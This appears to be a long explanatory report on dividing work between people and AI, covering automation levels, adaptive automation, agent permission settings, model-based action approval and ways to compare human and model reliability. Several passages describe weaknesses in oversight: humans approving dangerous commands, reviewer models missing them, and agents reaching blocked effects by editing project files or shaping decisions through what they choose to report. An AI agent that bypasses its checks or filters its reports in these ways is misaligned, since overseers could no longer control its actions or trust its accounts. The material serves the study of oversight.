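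Jamieson and Skraaning also describe practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a strict order, then dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the combinations don't fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weak evidence, but the airlines' problem is a general one. Even with the four-stage model, we can't say whether a system that analyses everything and decides nothing is more or less automated than one that does a little of both. This may not matter much for dividing up decisions, since a description of each stage is useful without an overall ranking.

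### Levels for AI agents

With an AI agent, a single language model may perform all four stages. If the vulnerability agent misreads a report while gathering information, its analysis, decision, patch and explanation to the engineer may all rest on the same misreading. A separate program at each stage might catch the mistake. The National Academies expect people to be least aware of what is happening, and most exposed to the consequences of errors, when AI handles a whole function from collecting data to acting on it.

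The same agent can also work at different levels for different actions. In one hour, the vulnerability agent might search a database without asking (level 7), propose a severity rating (level 4) and wait for approval before restarting a server (level 5). Zheng and colleagues therefore assign authority by action, with broad freedom for routine, reversible actions and stricter approval for those that are consequential or hard to undo. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) similarly advises software engineers to choose a level for each task and ask what checks would justify it. An agent may deserve a high level when rewriting code with extensive tests, but a low one when making the same change to code with no tests.

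People often see only an agent's summary of its work, which makes its level of automation ambiguous. An agent that patches 40 servers and then reports on the job seems to be at level 7. But if it chooses what to report, it is at level 9 for everything it leaves out, because at that level the machine decides what to tell the person. The same problem arises when a person must approve the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues observe that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without the right to make it. An engineer who approves every patch from the agent's shortlist has no say over flaws the agent left off the list.

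Giving people a better view of the machine's work may not be enough. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found in experiments that making automation more transparent had benefits when the automation controlled individual components. It failed to replicate those benefits when the automation took over executing procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

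Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define levels by what the user does, not by what the machine does. For the vulnerability agent, their five roles would look roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs the investigation and calls on the agent for searches or summaries |
| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over any part |
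| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off actions that the agent submits for approval |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the agent work |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. A company that adopts a better model therefore doesn't have to give it more autonomy, although it may have reason to. The user can also be another AI agent, so an "approver" on this scale may not be a person.

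The scale makes some differences clearer than the 1978 list does. A collaborator and a consultant both comment on the agent's plan, but only the collaborator can always take the work back, which is what matters when things go wrong. However, the scale doesn't divide the work into stages. An engineer might be an observer while the agent gathers reports, a collaborator in the analysis and an approver when it installs patches. Calling the whole arrangement level 2 or level 4 would hide most of these differences, and naming a role for each stage avoids this problem.

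Roles also describe what people are entitled to do, which may differ from what they do in practice. For example, an engineer who approves 300 patches a day without opening any of them has the role of approver but acts, at best, as an observer.

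## Adaptive automation: changing the division during operation

A division of work that suits a light workload may not suit a heavy one. With *adaptive automation*, the division changes during operation, so a machine might take over a task when the person is overloaded and hand it back later. Much of the early research concerned aircraft. By 1993 the US Navy had a programme on adaptive cockpits, and *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) set out interim guidelines for it. The permission settings of today's AI agents are a newer version of the same idea.

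### The control loop

An adaptive system works as a loop. It monitors the situation, the person or the machine. A *trigger*, often a threshold, determines when a whole task or one stage of it passes between the person and the machine, and another rule determines when it passes back.

Some US fighter aircraft have a system of this kind to stop them flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, takes control when a crash is imminent, flies clear and returns control to the pilot. According to the National Academies, it is credited with saving several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent.

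The rule for handing work back to people matters as much as the rule for when automation takes it over. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends keeping people's workload within a band, so automation should scale itself down when things become quieter. Having too little to do can be as disastrous as having too much, because people lose attention and stop following events.

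### Four triggers

The simplest trigger is a *critical event*, such as an imminent crash. The system doesn't need to measure the pilot, but designers have to work out in advance which events count.

A second option is to measure the operator's *performance* and change the division of work when it drops. This is the most direct measure of what designers care about, but the change comes only after the person has done badly. It also needs quick feedback. A publisher, for example, may learn of an editor's mistakes only when readers complain, months after a change would have helped.

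Physiological signals, such as heart rate or brain activity, might reveal overload before it causes mistakes, but a heart can beat faster for many reasons. A test of these signals as triggers for automation should also cover how much of the task is handed over. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu counted errors with either heart rate or performance as the trigger, and with either the whole task or only part of it handed over.

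The last kind of trigger uses a *model of the operator*, which predicts when people in general are likely to be overloaded or inattentive. It needs no sensors, but it cannot distinguish an alert operator from a drowsy one.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a performance trigger and a model-based one. Participants in a flight simulator did the tracking and fuel management tasks by hand while automation handled the engine status task. They also had to notice when the automation failed. Each person did three 30-minute sessions.

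In the model-based group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In the performance-based group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups had a low probability of detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Both adaptive groups then controlled the task manually for only ten of the 90 minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected significantly more failures than before.

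The participants got the task back because doing it made them better at checking the machine, whether or not they did it better than the machine. A rule that gives work to the more reliable party would not have produced this switch. But the experiment followed them for only about 40 minutes after the manual spell, so an employer can't use it to work out how often staff would need to do the task manually. The control groups had no break of any kind, so part of the benefit may have come from the interruption rather than the practice.

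### Who makes the switch

Automation is *adaptive* if the machine switches control between itself and the person, and *adaptable* if the person does. A pilot who turns on the autopilot is using adaptable automation, while a system that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground is adaptive.

In adaptable systems, people choose when to switch, so they can prepare for it. The National Academies report that such systems can also give people more trust in the automation and a better grasp of the situation. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the Academies summarise, found that adaptable systems generally did better than adaptive ones on workload, performance and user preference, though the evidence was limited. Adaptive systems, which switch automatically, can help when people are too busy to switch or don't know they need help. For example, a pilot who has lost consciousness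 can't ask the computer to pull up. Designers can combine the two by letting the person control ordinary switches and having the machine take over in a few emergencies.

Both arrangements can go wrong when the machine changes mode. An operator who doesn't notice the change may be surprised by what the machine does next, or may assume it is still doing a job it has handed back.

A system can also oscillate between human and automated control. Suppose the software company's vulnerability agent takes over triage when more than 20 reports are waiting and returns it when fewer than 20 are. The agent clears a few reports, the engineers get the job back and fall behind, and the agent takes over again. The usual remedy is to set two thresholds, such as taking over above 20 reports and handing back at five.

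The hardest problem is handing over control without context. An engineer who suddenly receives a half-installed patch needs to know which servers have it, what the agent tried and why it stopped. The National Academies say designers still need better methods for these transitions, including ways to avoid sudden peaks in workload and badly timed interruptions.

### Asking before each action

An AI agent's permission settings determine what it may do without asking. They are mostly adaptable automation, because the user picks a setting and can often change it during a job. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes three settings for agents that help run scientific computing jobs. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project folders but needs permission to submit a job or write elsewhere, partly because it might otherwise alter its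 own permissions. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation.

Asking for approval before each action leads to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. However, the same users do reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

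Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Testers stopped the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A model that judged the same commands stopped 89 per cent. The testers caught only six commands that the model let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

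The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than they would with their own files. The experiment also didn't measure how often the model blocks harmless commands, and Anthropic sells the product. But the gap is so large that, even with these limitations, routine human approval doesn't look like a strong safeguard.

Fatigue is only part of the reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what it will do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that an approver has to follow the agent's plan, foresee side effects and judge each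 step as an expert would, while trying to do their own work.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either, since developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent against 43 per cent).

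### Acting freely within limits

The next arrangement requires fewer approvals. The agent works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 need approval.

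That is still a lot of interruptions, and users often widen the limits to avoid them. Some Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it can write. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

As people gain experience with agents, they also give them more freedom. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets both changes as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

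That may be too generous. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check the remaining requests less closely, and found no sign that these developers compensated with more safeguards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not growing trust. A product that loosens its limits after repeated approvals could therefore be giving an agent more autonomy because the user is tired.

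How much autonomy people give AI seems to depend more on the person than on the kind of work. In the developer survey, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1 per cent. If developers were allocating work by comparative reliability, the activity would presumably matter more.

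### A second model as approver

In the newest arrangement, a second model decides which actions may go ahead and which need a person. Anthropic began making this the default in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions now start this way on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model checks an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, the second model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to a bad decision. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reviews the flagged actions. The slower check cuts the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raises the share of dangerous ones missed from 6.6 to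 17 per cent. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval goes back to the user.

OpenAI's version reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. In its illustration, the reviewer approves 713 of 720 requests. The agent finds another way in four of the seven denied cases, so the user is interrupted three times instead of 720.

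Published error rates for these systems differ enormously:

| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real actions by its staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic: commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of overeager agents, and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues: deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% | 31.9% of those checked |

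The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested an early version of Anthropic's system on tasks that left the target or the risk unclear. More than a third of the actions never reached the second model, because the agent got the same effect by editing project files. Among the actions it did check, the second model missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked. These rates don't apply to everyday work or to the current version, but they are a reason not to assume that an error rate measured on clear instructions holds for vague ones.

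Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to tidy up some code, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. In other cases the danger can't be seen from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in a sandbox, shows the approving model what happened, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with this system, compared with at least 14.8 per cent with each of six existing systems. The method works only for effects that a computer can undo, which excludes sent emails.

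### Whether the old triggers suit AI agents

The classic triggers mostly monitor the person and are designed on the assumption that the machine can safely take on extra work. That is a poor assumption for an AI agent. If many unusual vulnerability reports arrive at once and overwhelm the engineers, a workload trigger would give the agent more decisions just when the reports are least like those it has handled well. The engineers' workload is still worth measuring, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent has understood its task.

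Using critical events to trigger a change in the division is the method that carries over best to AI agents. In the developer survey, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and software can enforce much of this without measuring anyone's state of mind. However, Ji and colleagues showed that an agent may reach the same result by a route that isn't on the list of critical events.

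Performance triggers work if they measure the machine as well as the person. One example is returning control after three blocked actions. A company could also insert harmless test requests, as Anthropic did, and stop relying on approvals from anyone who misses them. Models of the operator are also somewhat useful, since the drop after 50 requests is a reason to ask less often. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often won't be enough. Physiological signals are the least useful, especially when an agent works overnight with no operator present.

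The older list of triggers does not include the model's own uncertainty. Agents add this trigger when they stop to ask a question, and Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a threshold on model confidence, this trigger fails when the agent is confidently wrong, so irreversible actions still need separate limits.

Permission requests also don't have engineers take the task back and do it themselves, which seems to be what helped participants in the 1996 experiment. An engineer who answers a request only says yes or no. The software company could have its engineers triage some reports by hand each week, but it would have to test whether this improves their judgment of an agent's commands, since the experiment showed an improvement in monitoring a simulated engine.

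## Measuring who is more reliable

Price's chart, the four-stage model and the permission settings of AI agents all call for the same information, which is how often people and models make mistakes on the work in question. Published scores rarely provide it, because they come from other cases, other people and often an older model. An organisation usually has to run its own comparison. The publisher of reference books could do this in six steps:

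1. Define the decision so that a scorer can mark it right or wrong. "Is this book accurate?" is too vague. "Is this sentence true on the day of publication, under our conventions for borders and dates?" is clear enough.
2. Draw a random sample from the sentences now waiting for a check. Sentences from published books are a poor choice, because the model may have met them in training. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this from programming tests, where models find the faulty file from a bug's description far more often in the test's own code collections than in others.
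3. Fix the ground truth before anyone sees the verdicts. Otherwise the scorer may talk themselves into accepting a plausible mistake.
4. Have editors and the model judge the same sentences separately, with the tools and deadlines they would have at work. If possible, mix the test into ordinary work, since people take more care when they know someone is watching, and some models also behave differently under test.
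5. Record the type of each error and multiply it by its cost, as in the earlier loss formula. Record "don't know" separately.
6. Compare losses within each kind of case before adding them up. The publisher should choose the kinds in advance, because anyone who tries fifty ways of grouping the results will find a group in which the weaker party seems ahead by luck.

### Why the average can mislead

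Suppose 90 per cent of the publisher's sentences are routine and 10 per cent are unusual, such as claims about disputed borders or obsolete units. In this invented example, the AI is better at the routine ones and people are better at the unusual ones:

| Who judges | Routine: % right | Unusual: % right | All: % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 95 | 55 | 91 |
| People | 89 | 79 | 88 |
| AI on routine, people on unusual | 95 | 79 | 93.4 |

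The AI is more accurate on average, because 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91%. A publisher that looked only at the averages would give the AI all the work and get 90 errors in every 1,000 sentences, compared with 66 if it split the work.

The average also depends on the mix of cases. The AI leads by 6 points on routine sentences and trails by 24 on unusual ones, so the two would tie if unusual sentences made up 20 per cent of the work. This matters when a test contains more hard cases than the job does, as many benchmarks do. If half the test sentences were unusual, people would lead by 84 to 75, although the AI makes fewer errors on the publisher's real mix.

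It is still useful to include extra unusual cases, because a random sample of 200 sentences would contain only about 20 of them. A gap of 24 points would then amount to about five sentences, which could easily be luck. The publisher could test 200 ordinary and 200 unusual sentences, then weight the results by their real shares, 90 and 10 per cent.

So far, every error has counted the same. If a routine error costs 1, the total loss per 1,000 sentences changes with the cost of an unusual error like this:

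| Cost of an unusual error | AI does everything | People do everything | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 120 | 66 |
| 3 | 180 | 162 | 108 |
| 10 | 495 | 309 | 255 |

If one party has to do all the work, it should be the AI as long as an unusual error does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a routine one. Above that ratio, it should be people, even though they make more errors in total.

Splitting has the lowest loss in every row, but the table leaves out the editors' time. Suppose checking one sentence adds half as much to the loss as a routine error. Sending 100 unusual sentences to editors then adds 50 to the loss and prevents 24 errors, so it lowers the total only if each of those errors adds more than about 2.1 times as much as a routine one. The AI should now do everything in the first row, but splitting is still better in the second, with a loss of 158 against 180. The table's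 figures are also correct only if the publisher can identify unusual sentences perfectly before it knows the answer.

In real comparisons too, the gap between people and AI varies a lot with the kind of case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with people recruited online, using questions from eight existing tests. Overall, the model scored 68.9 per cent and the people's majority votes scored 49.9 per cent. The model led by 32 points on a varied collection of reasoning problems but by only 8 on one test of detecting deception. On another deception test, the people scored slightly higher than the model, with 83.3 per cent against 81.7.

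That last result is weaker than it looks, because the difference is one question out of 60. The model was wrong and the people right on 8.9 per cent of all items, so even someone who always knew whose answer to use could not have raised accuracy above about 78 per cent. Averages alone don't reveal that limit, which is one reason to have both parties judge the same cases.

### A fair human baseline

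Researchers call people's score on a test of AI the *human baseline*. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of these baselines and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about whether people or AI perform better. A baseline can mislead because of which people took the test, what tools they used, how much time they had, or how researchers combined their answers.

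Which people to test depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That makes sense for comparing AI with people in general, but the publisher needs to know how well its own editors do. The choice can make a large difference. On graduate-level science questions, the individual participants in the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues scored 38.3 per cent and the model scored 68.2 per cent. Experts with doctorates scored 65 per cent on the larger set that these questions come from. Compared with them, the model's lead would shrink from 30 points to three.

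The tools people are allowed to use can matter just as much. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 published medical cases, in which an AI system got at least 80 per cent of the diagnoses right and 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists facing extremely difficult cases, and the researchers didn't let them search online or consult colleagues. The result may well show that the AI is good at diagnosis, but it is a poor estimate of how many such patients a hospital's doctors would misdiagnose, because those doctors can look things up and call a specialist.

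"The human score" is now ambiguous because people's ordinary tools include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build other AI agents, had two people attempt each task under conditions close to the AI's, with about four hours to work and permission to use Claude Code. The AI did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. This compares AI alone with a person using AI, which is useful to a company choosing between those two arrangements but doesn't measure what the people contributed.

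*TasteVal* (2026), which measures skill at designing and interpreting experiments, comes closer to isolating human judgment. Its 24 specialists could use the same AI coder as the systems they competed with, but had to design the experiments and interpret the results themselves. They had the same computing power and time as the systems, plus 4 to 16 paid hours beforehand to read up on the field. This kind of baseline is expensive, but critics can't easily object that the people were unprepared.

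Whether people or AI perform better can depend on the time limit. On a set of research-engineering tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Newer agents can work usefully for much longer, so the point at which experts overtake them has probably changed. The publisher should still test its editors at their real deadline. If they normally spend an hour on a difficult claim, a five-minute limit would understate their reliability, and allowing more time than they normally get would overstate it.

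Researchers can also make the human score much higher by combining several people's answers. If five people are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes baselines of this kind in a well-known set of language tests. For one test, researchers had five people answer each of 500 examples and reported the vote's accuracy, 93.6 per cent. A single person would probably have done worse. If the publisher assigns one editor to each sentence, it should compare the model with one editor.

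Voting improves accuracy less when people make the same mistakes. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, voting raised human accuracy from 43.5 to 49.9 per cent. In the close deception test, single raters scored 77.8 per cent, below the model's 81.7, but voting put people ahead. The model's answer was also chosen by vote, as the most common one in 20 attempts.

*TasteVal* counts the best of at least two human attempts, which favours people more than an average would. If two experts each succeed on half the tasks, independently of each other, at least one succeeds on 75 per cent. This best-of-two baseline is sensible for testing whether AI can match the best available expert, but it would mislead an employer who can afford only one expert and can't tell in advance which will do better.

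Readers need to know about these choices, even though none is wrong in itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. The publisher could keep the same record so that anyone who repeats the comparison next year knows what the old scores refer to.

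### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The most harmful errors may be so rare that a test finds none. Suppose the publisher worries about libel, and the model passes no libellous sentence in a test of 300. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the model fails on a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

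(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical *rule of three*, a model that makes no errors in 300 cases could still have an error rate as high as about 1 per cent. If it makes one error in those 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error.

An upper limit of 1 per cent on the error rate is not very reassuring when an error would do great harm. If a libel does as much harm as 10,000 wasted lookups, a model that made no errors in a test of 300 sentences could still have an expected harm equal to 100 wasted lookups per sentence, far more than it could save.

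The rule also applies to people, who are much slower to test. An editor who spends five minutes on each sentence would need 2,500 hours to judge 30,000 sentences. The publisher will probably have to estimate how often its editors make the rarest errors from old complaints and corrections, which include only the errors that somebody noticed. It may therefore have no good measurement of how often either its editors or the AI make the errors it fears most.

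The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. The software company's vulnerability agent, for instance, has occasional bad weeks in which it misses all ten serious flaws. A test on 300 reports covers only 30 weeks. If all 30 go well, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one bad week in ten, but the company needs to know whether bad weeks come more often than one in 18. Ruling that out would take 54 good weeks in a row, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

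Testers can find failures faster by trying to cause them, for example by writing sentences that seem harmless but defame someone. This can show that a failure exists and what triggers it, but testers can't work out a failure rate from it unless they also know how often such sentences appear in real work.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The publisher can research any sentence in its sample, whatever the editor decided about it. Many organisations can't check every case this way, because their decisions determine which outcomes they see. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. Past records therefore lack outcomes for many of the cases on which a person and a model disagree. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

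Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) dealt with missing outcomes in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and the law directs them to consider the risk that a defendant won't return to court. The researchers knew which released defendants had failed to appear, but couldn't know what the jailed ones would have done.

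In a hypothetical example, an algorithm would jail 100 people whom the judges released, and release 100 whom they jailed. If 40 people in the first group missed their court dates, the algorithm would have prevented 40 missed dates. It could have caused anywhere from 0 to 100 in the second group, but we can't tell how many from the records because those people were in jail. The algorithm is better than the judges only if fewer than 40 of them would have missed their court dates.

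Estimating the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were free is risky, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. One of the researchers' solutions used the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges released many more people than others. They started with the defendants whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes they knew, and had the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until the total share in jail matched that of the stricter judges. They then compared how often the remaining defendants and those released by the stricter judges failed to appear in court. This comparison uses only observed outcomes, because the algorithm only adds people to those the lenient judges had already jailed.

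In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. This is strong evidence that the algorithm predicted them better than the judges did. The result is less conclusive about who should decide, because a judge may have jailed someone for a reason other than flight risk, and that would count as a bad prediction in the comparison.

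The method requires decision-makers who differ in strictness but get similar cases. An organisation without them can let through a small random share of the cases it would normally reject, provided the harm is tolerable. For example, a bank could make a few small loans to applicants it would normally turn down, but a hospital couldn't reasonably send home patients whom its doctors consider seriously ill.

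### When the answer key is wrong

Even when every case has an outcome or a label, the label may be a person's opinion. Suppose a senior editor writes the answer key and is right 95 per cent of the time. The editor would score 100 per cent against that key, while a model that made no mistakes would score 95 per cent. Scoring against such a key can't show that a model is more reliable than the person who wrote it.

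Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a partial way around this that uses only how often people agree with each other and with the model. It begins with an upper limit on how accurate people can be. Two editors who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one editor's being right makes it no less likely that another is, then they are both right at least as often as the product of their individual accuracies. For a large group of editors, this gives:

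average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between pairs)

If pairs of editors agree on 81 per cent of sentences, the average editor can be right on at most 90 per cent.

The researchers then set a lower limit on the model's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the editors' majority verdict. They assume that where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If so, the model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority. If it agrees on 93 per cent of sentences, it is at least three percentage points more accurate than the average editor, even though nobody knows the right answer for any sentence. The publisher would need a large enough sample to be sure that the gap wasn't luck.

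With this method, Xu, Walder and Xu found that some models had probably overtaken the average human annotator at judging the sentiment of a text and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Beating the average annotator is easier than beating the best one or a majority vote.

The assumption about the model's mistakes is the weak point. Language models learn from human writing, so they may repeat common misconceptions. If the editors all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the model gives the same answer, the method counts the shared mistake as evidence of the model's accuracy.

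The publisher can improve the key by paying for more research on some of the sentences. The obvious ones to recheck are those where the model and the key disagree, and whoever rechecks them shouldn't know which verdict came from the model. But rechecking only the disagreements would leave shared mistakes in the key, so the publisher should also recheck a random sample of the sentences where everyone agreed.

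More research won't settle a disagreement about a convention, such as whether Moldova's short stretch of riverbank makes it a Danube country. The publisher could score both parties under each convention. If the higher scorer depends on the convention, the publisher has to choose the convention before it can choose who does the checking.

### Models that guess

Accuracy scores treat a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad, so guessing on true-or-false questions raises a model's score. A model that can judge 60 of 100 sentences correctly and guesses at random on the rest will get about 80 right, while one that judges the same 60 correctly and answers "I don't know" on the others will get 60. The second model would be more useful to a publisher with editors available, because it identifies the 40 sentences they need to check. The first would give them about 20 wrong verdicts that they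 couldn't distinguish from the correct ones.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency with a set of factual questions, and defines its scores in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. A net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

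Two models that the firm compared in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on an earlier version of the test, show what accuracy leaves out. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63 per cent and a hallucination rate of 51 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50 and 15 per cent. In every 100 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |
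| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |

GPT-6 Astra is 13 points ahead of Argon on accuracy, but their net scores are almost equal, at 43 and 42. The publisher's choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Argon gives 11 fewer wrong answers but leaves 24 more questions for an editor, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an unanswered question.

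The differences were even larger on the updated test in autumn 2026. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported hallucination rates of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have ranked that model near the top, because only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

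The rate covers only the questions the model failed to get right, so a rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are wrong. The rate is a poor guide on its own, because a model that refused every question would score zero. Carbon guesses more than Argon and gives about five wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with Argon's two. But it also gets ten more right, and its net score is higher, 54 to 46.

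Margondai and colleagues argue that human experts usually know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. Argon's 4 per cent is evidence that this isn't true of every model, at least for factual questions. But the test has no human scores, so it can't show whether editors guess more or less than Argon. To find out, the publisher could add sentences that nobody can verify, such as reports of unrecorded private conversations, and count how often the editors and the model call them true or false anyway.

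## Sending each case to the person or the model

Once a publisher has measured how often its editors and its model make mistakes, it can decide for each sentence whether to accept the model's judgment or send the sentence to an editor. Software usually has to make this choice before anyone knows the right answer, so it relies on estimates of how likely the editor and the model each are to be wrong.

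### A rule for a single case

If choosing who handles one sentence has no effect on the others, the publisher can minimise its total loss by taking the cheaper option every time. An editor's mistakes have a cost, and so does the editor's time, which gives this rule for a case *x*:

defer *x* if loss if the model decides > loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time

Both losses are expected losses, as in the earlier formula. Suppose the loss is 10 for printing a falsehood, 1 for wrongly flagging a true sentence, and 0.5 for an editor's time on one sentence. The model classifies the sentence about the Danube as true, and verdicts like this are right 85 per cent of the time. Accepting the verdict has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. If the editor's expected loss from errors is 0.5, adding the loss for time gives deferral an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the editor should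 judge the sentence.

Now suppose the model calls the sentence false, again with an 85 per cent chance of being right. A mistake would only mean flagging a true sentence, so the expected loss is 0.15. That is less than the cost of the editor's time, so the model should decide this case. When one kind of error is this much worse than the other, the publisher needs a separate confidence threshold for each verdict.

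### Looking only at the model's confidence

The older way to apply the rule is *selective prediction*, in which the model answers when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Handing over a case always carries the same penalty, *c*. If the penalty for a mistake is 1, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0.1, the threshold is 90 per cent.

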